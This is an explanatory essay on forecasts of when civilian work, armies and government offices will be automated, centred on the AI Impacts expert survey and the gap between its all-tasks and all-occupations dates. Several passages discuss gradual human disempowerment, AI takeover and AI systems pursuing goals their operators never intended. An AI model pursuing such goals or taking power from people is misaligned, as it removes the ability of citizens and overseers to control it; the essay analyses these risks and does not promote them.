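# Forecasts of when work, armies and government administration will be automated, and in what order

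## The three kinds of automation and why their order matters

Automation means having machines do work that people do. For about a decade, researchers have been asking experts when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do the work of translators, surgeons or all workers, and most published forecasts are about civilian jobs. Scholars of security and of public administration have written about automating armies and government offices, usually without referring to the job forecasts. Very few writers have asked which of the three domains will be automated first and how long the others will take to follow.

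Labor automation means machines doing the work of civilian occupations. A bookkeeper's job is partly automated if software matches invoices to payments and the bookkeeper resolves the mismatches. The lift attendant's job has disappeared because passengers press the buttons and the machinery does the rest. Labor would be completely automated if every occupation disappeared in this way.

Military automation covers the functions of armed forces, from analysis and targeting to fighting and command. It is partial when, for example, a drone keeps its camera on a vehicle while a human operator decides whether to fire. No country has fully automated its military, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical dictator who builds an army and police force of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty.

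Administrative automation means machines doing the work of government offices, from processing cases to advising and deciding. The UK tax authority, HMRC, runs a digital assistant that had over 5.48 million interactions in 2024. The International Growth Centre's *Harnessing AI and Data for Tax Administration* (2026) reports that 62% of them needed no human adviser. Single cases can already be fully automated. A German tax office, for example, can issue an income tax assessment without any official looking at the return, but no tax office handles all its work, including appeals, without officials.

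### Four events that forecasts merge

A forecast that some kind of work "will be automated by 2040" can refer to any of four events. The first is feasibility, when a machine becomes able to do the task. The second is when the machine becomes cheaper than a person. The third is adoption, when somebody starts using it. The fourth is dispensability, when the institution becomes able to carry on even if everyone who used to do the work left or refused to do it. Forecasters hardly ever ask about dispensability. The best-known survey questions ask when machines could do the work better and more cheaply, so they don't cover adoption either.

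German tax offices show how far apart these events can be. The federal tax code lets an office assess a return by machine if nothing in the case requires an official. In Baden-Württemberg, members of the state parliament asked about a remark, attributed to the finance minister, that AI was already processing 18% of income tax returns. The ministry replied, in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026), that 18% was the share of cases fully automated in 2025 and that these did not involve AI. A risk management system selects the returns that need human review and lets the others through. Automating simple returns was therefore feasible without modern AI.

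Adoption has still been slow. Across Germany, the fully automated share of tax returns rose from 12.9% in 2022 to 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024, according to a government answer to parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). At that pace it would reach half of all returns in the early 2040s, though this is an extrapolation from three data points, not a forecast. Tax office staffing fell by less than 1%, from the equivalent of 97,603 full-time staff in 2022 to 96,901 in 2024. The states' tax administrations as a whole, which include the computing departments, shrank by about 24 people out of nearly 107,000. About 6,900 tax office posts were vacant in 2024, so the software may have been covering for staff the offices could not find, but these figures are not enough to tell.

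Dispensability is even further off. If every German tax official walked out tomorrow, the computers could perhaps go on assessing one return in six, but nobody would hear the appeals. The OECD's *AI in Government* describes a similar division of work in other tax administrations, where AI systems handle routine issues and leave complex disputes to experts. In India, tax collection still depended on audit teams after AI was adopted. The IGC reports that using AI did not significantly raise the tax actually collected, because those teams lacked the resources to follow up.

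### Why rulers have needed people

It matters whether people are dispensable, because being needed gives them power. Rulers have depended on workers for revenue, on soldiers for force and on officials to carry out orders. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can deliberately delay orders they dislike. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings.

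*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on the rise of democracy, collects the historical evidence for a link between people's usefulness and their rights. Most universal suffrage laws in Europe date from around major wars, when governments wanted large armies and offered political rights in return for service. Wars also cost money, and citizens who paid higher taxes asked for the vote. In Britain and the United States, owners of capital had reason to tolerate redistributive policies such as universal schooling because, towards the end of the nineteenth century, they came to depend on an educated workforce. Another popular theory, that elites gave way because citizens had guns, fits the evidence poorly, since countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Von Knebel warns that the samples are small and there are many confounding factors,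 and the review deliberately leaves out revolutions, so the evidence makes the link plausible but doesn't prove it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) draw a general argument about AI from this history. They argue that large systems such as economies and states serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labor and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and more or less willing. AI that replaces this labor and thought removes the second reason and weakens the first. A state that can draw its revenue from automated firms has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. With automated security forces and offices, it no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order and needs fewer officials who might object. Ordinary competition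 is enough to cause this, without an AI rebelling or anyone planning a coup, because firms and governments that keep slower and costlier humans fall behind.

Oil states offer a partial precedent. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares a future state living off AI revenue to governments that live off oil and so have little incentive to look after their people. The comparison of incentives is sound, but the paper overstates it by wrongly placing most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman in abject poverty. Von Knebel more accurately describes Gulf rulers as providing services to consolidate their power. People can live comfortably under a government that does not need them and still have very little say in it.

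*Gradual Disempowerment* gives no dates of its own and does not rank the three domains. Kulveit and colleagues allow that different systems may drift away from human interests "at different rates", and they expect a worse outcome if the failures are correlated. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, co-author David Duvenaud gave a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. That figure also includes faster AI takeovers, and it does not indicate whether armies or offices would be automated first.

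### Votes, laws and property

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, objects that people have protections that do not depend on being useful. If human wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than half and give the money to people. Presidents and company heads would keep their formal powers and have capable AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. The notes conclude that extreme concentration of power among a few humans is the more likely result, unless the AI systems themselves pursue goals their operators never intended.

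On ownership, Duvenaud replies that English landowners held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution and still missed out on most of the new wealth. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point, citing the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital will not by itself keep humans in control. Elections may continue but decide less and less. Duvenaud expects that every politician will promise to protect jobs but that competition with other countries will prevent them from doing so. Laws depend on a government's reasons for keeping them, and one reason has been that a productive economy needs people who can move and work freely. Duvenaud concedes that he doesn't have "a slam-dunk story" for why humans could not go on collecting a small rent forever.

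The two sides disagree far more about the fate of the elite than about the fate of everyone else. The critical notes accept that states would lose their incentive to put citizens first, and that only a small fraction of humans would own significant capital. Most people would have few shares and one vote each, so labor, military service and office work remain the main things they could withhold. The objection therefore narrows the argument, but the order of automation still matters.

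Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats the population as far too passive. People who expect to lose their livelihoods organize. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers bargained over AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, so there may be no single order of automation to forecast. The order still matters when people resist, because human soldiers can at least in principle refuse to act against them, as those the British government sent against the Luddites could have.

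### Losing leverage together or in turn

If workers, soldiers and officials all lost their leverage within two or three years, there would be no conscripts or clerks left to sympathize with dismissed workers, and parliaments would have hardly any time to write new protections. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* describes the main threat as a combination of this sort, in which better surveillance, production without workers and autonomous weapons increase the power of elites and reduce their dependence on everyone else.

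If the same losses were spread over thirty years, people would have some warning. The critical notes on *Gradual Disempowerment* give this as a reason for calm, since people will understand the problem better once it has begun and can use AI to respond. People who are still needed can also bargain for those who are not. *Position* urges governments to pass AI taxes early because they may have no incentive to do so later.

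Yet a slow sequence could be worse than a sudden break. Each step may not alarm people enough to provoke resistance, and each leaves fewer people able to resist the next. Kulveit and colleagues note that redistribution, the natural remedy for lost wages, makes people dependent on the state that pays them. That dependence has limits while people still staff the army and the civil service. If both are automated ten years later, the recipients will have nothing left to bargain with, and by then they may have stopped trying.

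Much would depend on which domain was automated first. If it were the army, strikes by human workers would still hurt the ruler, and von Knebel thinks that citizens who pay for wars through their taxes might keep some protection. But strikers would face a force that does not hesitate. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* raises the prospect of robot soldiers following orders that human soldiers would balk at, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) leaves open whether military AI could allow for disobedience. If civilian work were automated first, soldiers and officials could still block the ruler, though they are a small part of the population and might use that power for their own benefit. If government administration were automated first, officials could no longer quietly obstruct the ruler, but the ruler would still need taxpayers and troops.

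### How to read the forecasts

Most forecasts are given as a median year, the year by which the forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened. The range around the median matters just as much. Someone might give a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2110. Quoting only "2045" leaves out the eighty years between the 10% and 90% dates, most of which fall after the median. A survey's median can also hide disagreement, since a group median of 2045 can come from people who roughly agree or from two camps decades apart. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines that can do every task about seventy years before machines that can do every occupation.

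How likely one event is to come before another depends on how the two are related as well as on their median forecast dates, and surveys seldom measure that relationship. Suppose that, as seen from 2026, one event has a median date of 2040 and another has a median date of 2050. If the two were independent, and each had a constant chance of happening in any given year, the event with the earlier median would come first only about 63% of the time. If the same advances in AI drove both, the order could be close to certain.

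Scenarios do describe that dependence. A scenario, such as *AI 2027*, is a detailed account of one possible future in which one development leads to the next on stated dates. The dates are part of the story, and its writers need not think this future is the most likely one. Each added detail makes the whole scenario less probable, even though it makes the account easier to believe. A survey gives probabilities for events, which a scenario usually lacks, but doesn't explain how those events come about.

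## What AI researchers forecast for all tasks and for all occupations

The best-known survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' methods *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have released them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relies on the 2023 round. Researchers answered that round in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched, so their answers predate most of the AI systems now in use. Other groups have newer forecasts. In spring 2026, for example, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with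 80% success by 2030.

In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance for every occupation by 2116. The two events sound almost identical, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that they do not know what explains the gap.

### Who took part

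AI Impacts invites researchers to its surveys based on where they have published. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people with recent papers at NeurIPS and ICML, which its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes as major machine learning conferences. The 2022 invitations went to a random half of the previous year's authors, because AI Impacts was sharing the addresses with another survey, and 738 people took part. For the 2023 survey it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). It found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded, more than in any earlier survey of AI researchers.

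To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. In 2023 the question about all tasks received 1,714 usable answers and the one about all occupations received 774. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should hold similar views on average, so a large difference between their answers should come from the questions.

### What the two questions ask

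High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's term for the first event, is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts defined the second event, full automation of labor (FAOL), as the point when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that machines could do them without human help, to a higher standard and at lower cost than people. For both events, respondents had to ignore anything "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. Both definitions also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither date is a forecast of job losses.

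AI Impacts also presented the two questions differently. It told respondents who were asked about HLMI to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but did not give this instruction to those asked about FAOL. Before the FAOL respondents estimated when all occupations would be automatable, they estimated this for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last.

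Later writers sometimes misstate the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The respondents were forecasting when machines would meet a much higher standard, doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### From three answers to a curve

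Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. AI Impacts asked half of them how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. It asked the rest for the probability that the milestone would be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL, and within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI. The 40-year figure came from a mistake in an earlier round that AI Impacts kept for consistency.

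Three points do not give a probability for every year, so the analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers. They used the gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and rises towards 100%. Its cumulative form, the probability that the event has happened within *t* years, is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over time, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total come to 100%. For each person the analysts chose the *k* and θ that made the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible.

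*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, reports that the median answers in the fixed-probabilities group were a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. For someone who gave all three answers, a gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fits closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates.

Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot pass through every set of three points. One respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the value on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Adamczewski found poor fits like this in more than 15% of cases. But replacing the gamma with curves that match all three points barely changed the group result, so the choice of curve is not a serious problem for the headline dates.

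The last step is to average the curves. For each future year the analysts took the mean of everyone's probabilities:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j(t)$$

The published 50% year is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It can be far from the date given by the middle respondent. If half the group were certain that an event would happen by 2040 and the other half were certain that it never would, the average would stay at 50% from 2040 onwards.

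Averaging probabilities is less sensitive to extreme answers than averaging years. Some respondents wrote "never", which the 2023 analysts recorded as 100 million years. As a result, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL in the fixed-probabilities group was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. When the analysts average probabilities, an answer of "never" counts as a probability of zero for every year.

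Respondents split into two camps on FAOL. Adamczewski found that the probabilities they gave for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The average reaches 50% in 2116, roughly when the high cluster starts to outweigh the low one, and very few respondents may have foreseen a date close to that themselves. The skeptical cluster also keeps the average from reaching high probabilities until much later. Adamczewski's rerun of the original method put the 50% year for FAOL at 2110 instead of 2116, and the average did not reach 80% until 2843. Opinions on HLMI were also spread out but did not form two camps, and the average for HLMI reached 80% in 2110.

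Adamczewski prefers the median probability for each year to the mean, but has very little confidence that it is better. The reanalysis also pools the two questions, treating them as two wordings of one question. This gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The pooled date is reasonable for someone who wants a single number, but it hides the disagreement between the two sets of answers, which bears directly on when workers could become dispensable.

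Writers who report a date from the survey usually give only the HLMI date, which is earlier than the FAOL date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### The dates and how they moved

The table shows the years Grace and colleagues report for the average probability reaching 10% and 50%, for each round. A dash means the year is not in the main text of their paper.

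| Round | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | — | 2061 | before 2037 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | — | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The paper gives the 2016 median for FAOL as 2136 in its text and 2138 in its table. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 median for HLMI as 2059. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues attribute the change in that figure to small corrections in the code and data cleaning.

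The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Over the same periods, the date for FAOL moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier. Using the fixed-probabilities answers, Grace and colleagues found both 2023 shifts statistically significant (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and p = 0.0052 for FAOL), so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. As far as the analysts could tell, the wider set of conferences did not cause the shifts either, since the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

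The researchers brought forward their forecasts for individual tasks far less than their forecasts for machines that can do everything. The survey also asked when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song, and 32 of these had also appeared in 2022. On average, the dates for those 32 moved one year closer, though 11 moved further away. Compared with 2016, 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Grace and colleagues mention the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicized open letters on AI safety in 2023, but the survey cannot show whether these changed respondents' minds.

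The forecast date for automating all occupations moved 48 years in little over one year, which makes it a weak basis for planning. The HLMI forecast has been steadier, though respondents still disagreed widely. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, about one person in seven answered 4% or less and about one in seven answered 75% or more. Respondents may not have realized how far apart they were, since only 10% chose "a lot" when asked separately how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI.

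Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then projected the same pace forward. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, for example, would need another twenty. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far below the 93 they gave for FAOL. The calculation ignores any acceleration, although 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% thought it had been slower. But it treats each area separately, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the typical one.

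### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

AI Impacts assigned the two forms of the question at random, so it could measure how much the form alone affects the answer. People who received fixed probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by about 2040, while those who received fixed years gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, by about 2057. The fixed-years form also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

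Grace and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The published year of 2047 is a compromise between two groups that gave quite different answers. This problem affects the shift since 2022 less than it affects the date, because both rounds mixed the two forms. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined answer of 37 years.

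The 2116 date for FAOL rests on weaker evidence than the 2047 date for HLMI because the sample was smaller, opinion was split, and the estimate required more extrapolation. The last year AI Impacts offered the fixed-years group was 2073, 50 years away. For that year, the mean answer for FAOL was 25% and the median was 10%. Most people in this group therefore never said when they thought the chance would reach 50%, and the analysts had to estimate the date from the extended gamma curves. HLMI required less extrapolation because the mean answer had already passed 50% by the last year offered.

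The gap between tasks and occupations also appears without curve fitting. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities stated directly how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, and their median answers were 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

### Whether the respondents are typical

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, so its results could be misleading if the other 85% think differently. That rate is not unusual for such a large survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but which suggested about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. To raise the response rate, AI Impacts ran a trial in which it offered one group of researchers $50 and another group nothing, and it extended the offer to everyone when the paid group responded substantially more often. The invitation described the topic only as "the future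 of AI progress", to limit how much strong views about AI risk influenced who responded.

Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it, and at least 90% of those who saw any given question answered it. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject probably did not dominate the sample.

AI Impacts found that women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, though they were only around a tenth of those invited. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a somewhat earlier date. AI Impacts argues against bias mainly in relation to the survey's questions about human extinction, and it cannot directly learn what dates the non-respondents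 would have given. Still, the known differences look small compared with the 17-year gap between the forecasts from the two forms of the question.

Careful sampling shows what AI researchers believe, not whether they are right. Grace and colleagues stress that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Some answers have already proved too cautious. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI has since solved several.

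### Armies and government offices

ESPAI had no question about when armies or government offices would be automated. The four occupations for which respondents had to forecast a date are all civilian, and none of the 39 tasks involves fighting, military command or deciding cases in a public office. Respondents did rate how much concern various dangers deserved over the next thirty years, and 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. They gave no date for this, and Grace and colleagues point out that a high rating could mean that people thought the danger likely, disastrous, or both.

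The general questions implicitly cover soldiers and officials, because these are occupations too. Anyone who gives a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116 must give at least a 50% chance that they could do an infantry soldier's or a tax inspector's job by then. The survey thus implies a latest date for feasibility in all three domains, but no order among them. The FAOL answer is consistent with armies becoming automatable in 2035 or in 2115.

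Even this limit does not cover all government work, because the respondents set aside work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, the example AI Impacts gave them. Some other decisions of courts, ministries and military commanders may also be excluded if the law requires, or the public insists, that a person make them. The survey does not specify how much of the state's work that would exclude.

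## Why the two answers lie about seventy years apart

An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large, complicated task. Either way, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation too, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL the same chance only 69 years later. The gap was wider in the earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

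On a literal reading, the tasks in a hospital include deciding what to do next and noticing that a plan has stopped working, since nurses and doctors do both at work. On that reading, a machine that could manage every task one at a time could also run a ward.

Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any respondent was inconsistent. Because AI Impacts assigned respondents to the questions at random, the gap should come from the questions themselves. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes but don't settle on any.

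### The gap in the raw answers

The table shows respondents' answers before any curve fitting, as Adamczewski reports them. The first three rows come from people who received fixed probabilities and the last two from people who received fixed years.

| Answer | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Median years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Median years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
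| Median years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Mean chance within 10 years | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Mean chance within 20 years | 34.7% | 12.3% |

The two groups already disagreed about the coming decade, so wild guesses about the next century don't fully explain the gap. Its size varies with the probability level and the way the answers are combined. The median answers differ by 35 years at a 10% chance and by 50 years at the other two levels. On the averaged curves that Grace and colleagues published, the 10% dates (2027 and 2037) are only ten years apart, while the 50% dates are 69 years apart, which is the source of the "seventy years" figure. In Adamczewski's rerun of the same method, the 80% dates are more than 700 years apart.

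The gap varies so much partly because respondents who think an event very unlikely can greatly delay the date when the average reaches 50%. Suppose that 40% of respondents give FAOL almost no probability, however far ahead they look. The average can then never rise above about 60%, and it reaches 50% only when the other respondents average 83%, since 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5. Suppose also that those other respondents expect the same chance of success every year and put their own 50% date 20 years away, in 2043. They would reach 83% after about 52 years, so the published date would be 2075, even though most respondents said 2043.

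The real FAOL group was less neatly divided, but it did contain many skeptics: its median answer was a 10% chance within 50 years. For HLMI, the median answer was a 50% chance within 40 years, and an answer of 10% was only at about the 15th percentile.

Averaging widens the gap at some points but does not create it. Adamczewski used the median, which a large minority of skeptics cannot lower in the way they lower the mean, and got 50% dates for both questions very similar to those the mean gives. Averaging also does not explain why a question about occupations produced so many more skeptics than a question about tasks.

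### A long list of jobs

HLMI and FAOL both require machines to succeed at everything on a long list, which is much harder than succeeding at a typical item. Suppose that each of ten occupations has a 90% chance of being automatable by some year, and that the ten are independent of one another. The chance that all ten are automatable by then is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

For an even chance that all ten occupations could be automated, each would need a probability of about 93%. If each had a 50% chance of becoming automatable within 20 years, and its yearly chance stayed the same until that happened, it would reach 93% after about 78 years. In 2023, someone who expected a typical job to become automatable in the early 2040s could therefore have put the date for all ten at around 2100 without being more pessimistic about any of them.

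Real occupations are not independent, since the same advance in AI might make translators, bookkeepers and paralegals automatable together. If all ten jobs depended only on the same breakthrough, the chance for the whole list would be 90%. Still, the example shows that a gap of many decades between "most jobs" and "all jobs" can arise without any delay in adoption.

But it has a flaw as an explanation of the survey result. The same arithmetic applies to tasks, and there are more tasks than occupations because each occupation involves many. A respondent who applied the arithmetic correctly to both questions would never put HLMI first. The explanation works only if people allowed for the length of the list when they thought about jobs but forgot to when they thought about tasks.

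They may have done so, but part of the gap appears with single jobs too. The FAOL group also gave dates for four named occupations, and its dates for two of them, surgeon and AI researcher, were later than the HLMI group's date for every task. Each of those forecasts covers only one occupation, so something other than a long list of jobs made it look harder than all tasks together.

### Feasibility or adoption

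The survey told respondents to think about feasibility. This contradicts a common reading of the gap, that machines will be capable of all work by about 2047 and employers will take until 2116 to use them everywhere. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* interprets FAOL in roughly this way, describing it as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment".

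Respondents may not have followed the instruction. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people take the survey while explaining aloud what they think each question means. Based on these tests, Grace and colleagues wrote in their 2024 preprint that some respondents might have taken FAOL to require adoption, a remark they left out of the 2025 journal version. The names of the milestones could encourage this mistake, because "full automation of labor" sounds like it describes an economy and "high-level machine intelligence" a machine.

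The answers about named occupations make it hard to believe that this mistake added seventy years. AI Impacts used the same definition for those occupations as for FAOL, so anyone thinking about adoption should have given later dates for them too. Yet the respondents expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to be automatable before the other group expected HLMI, so if they allowed time for adoption in those two jobs, they did not allow much.

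It would also be a strange forecast, because it means that for nearly seventy years employers would keep paying people for work that machines could do better and more cheaply. Adoption can be slow, as the German tax offices show, and some respondents may have expected lasting resistance from unions, voters or professional bodies. But the survey had no question about how long adoption would take.

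### An undisturbed future for science

AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People in the FAOL group may have allowed for wars, pandemics or an AI catastrophe, which would have made their dates later.

The raw answers allow a rough check on how much disruption they would have had to expect. In an undisturbed world, FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI, so

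$$P(\text{FAOL}) \geq P(\text{no disruption}) \times P(\text{HLMI, given no disruption})$$

The mean chance within ten years was 6.0% for FAOL and 18.3% for HLMI. If disruption explained this gap, the chance of a decade without major disruption could be at most 6.0/18.3, or about one third. The FAOL group would therefore have had to believe there was roughly a two-in-three chance of a major disruption to science by 2033. The 20-year answers imply almost the same figure. This calculation is inexact because it treats each group as one person with the group's average beliefs, but a more careful one is unlikely to give a small number.

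Elsewhere in the survey, respondents were worried but far less pessimistic than that. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a mean answer of 14.4% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. Respondents did not give probabilities for wars or pandemics, which would have to account for most of the remaining risk within ten years. The FAOL group also never saw the sentence about disruption, so its members would have had to think of the problem themselves. Some probably did, but the missing instruction can hardly explain most of the gap.

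### What people picture as a task

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about "every task." In that case, HLMI would be a forecast about desk work, and the extra decades for occupations would be the time needed to build robots with good enough hands.

Slow progress in robotics does not explain the gap well, given respondents' other answers. They expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, sooner than they expected HLMI. Of the four named occupations, they placed AI researcher last, though it needs far less dexterity than surgery. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named one in computing and mathematics.

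A more promising idea is that people take "task" to mean something short and well specified, with a clear end. An occupation also includes vague responsibilities, such as working out what the real problem is or keeping a difficult client. On this reading, the HLMI group was forecasting when machines could carry out any instruction, while the FAOL group was forecasting when they could work without being instructed.

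Two of the survey's questions come close to testing this. One of the 39 narrow tasks was to take a research question stated in one sentence, run a machine learning study to answer it, and write a paper that a leading conference could accept. Respondents expected this in 19 years. They expected the occupation of AI researcher to become automatable later than all 39 tasks, the last of which, solving a famous open problem in mathematics, was 27 years away. Much of the difference may come from work the task leaves out, above all choosing the research question.

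The comparison is imperfect because the occupation question required machines to be better and cheaper than human researchers, while the task question required only an acceptable paper and set no limit on cost. Still, the two descriptions cover much of the same work, and the answers are at least eight years apart.

Respondents also expected HLMI three years before AI could solve that famous open problem, which suggests that they did not take "every" quite literally. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because most mathematicians cannot solve such problems either, so a machine could outperform human workers at every task without solving this one.

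Grace and colleagues' 19-year projection from respondents' own research areas came close to the HLMI date, which also fits the narrow-tasks explanation. Many areas of AI research, such as speech recognition, are well-specified tasks, so respondents may have had such tasks in mind for both estimates. The projection cannot show that the HLMI date is the better forecast for whole jobs. Other research areas, such as reinforcement learning, are methods, and AI could reach human level at all tasks while many methods remained far from it.

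More recent evidence suggests that asking about occupations does not always lead forecasters to give dates in the next century. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster said 2047, assuming that this happens before 2100. The answer may have been earlier because that condition rules out very late dates, the question leaves out manual jobs, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. But the forecasters were still considering whole occupations when they gave a date near the middle of this century.

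### The questions that came first

The FAOL group gave dates for the four named jobs, and for one they expected to be among the last automated, before they were asked about all occupations. Their date for all occupations could hardly be earlier than the latest of those dates.

These questions could have made the final forecast later in two ways. Respondents may have judged "all occupations" by the difficulty of the examples they had just considered, such as surgery. They may also have made each answer later than the one before. Someone who had already said 30 years for AI researchers and 60 for the last job might have felt that "all" should be later still.

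The answers about FAOL and about the last occupation moved together between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. After the analysts trimmed extreme answers, the average time to a 50% chance of automation fell by about 38 years for FAOL and about 32 years for the last occupation, but barely changed for truck drivers. Respondents apparently based their FAOL answer on the hardest job they could think of, which is the correct way to answer the question.

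The lead-in may have corrected a mistake instead of causing one. Someone asked about "every task" with no preparation may think of a few typical tasks and forget the difficult ones. If AI Impacts had first asked the HLMI group to name the hardest task they knew, it might have given later dates too. The survey cannot show which group thought more clearly.

The narrow tasks may also have influenced people, but probably in a similar way in both groups. Each of the 39 tasks received around 250 estimates, and each person estimated four tasks, which implies roughly 2,400 people. Most members of both groups must therefore have answered questions about tasks at some stage. Only the FAOL group had the extra step of considering named jobs.

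They don't fully explain the gap either. Respondents gave late dates for surgeons and AI researchers before they had to name a last job, so the step from the last job to all jobs cannot have caused those dates.

### Machines in charge

People may also resist what full automation implies. If machines can do every task better than people, they can also manage a company, plan a war and run a ministry. Competition would push firms to let them. If a company automated every job except the chief executive's, the human executive would slow everything else down, and a rival that had automated that job too might drive the company out of business. The result looks more like a transfer of power to machines than an improvement in tools. Respondents who think of AI as a tool may have pushed the date far into the future to avoid that conclusion.

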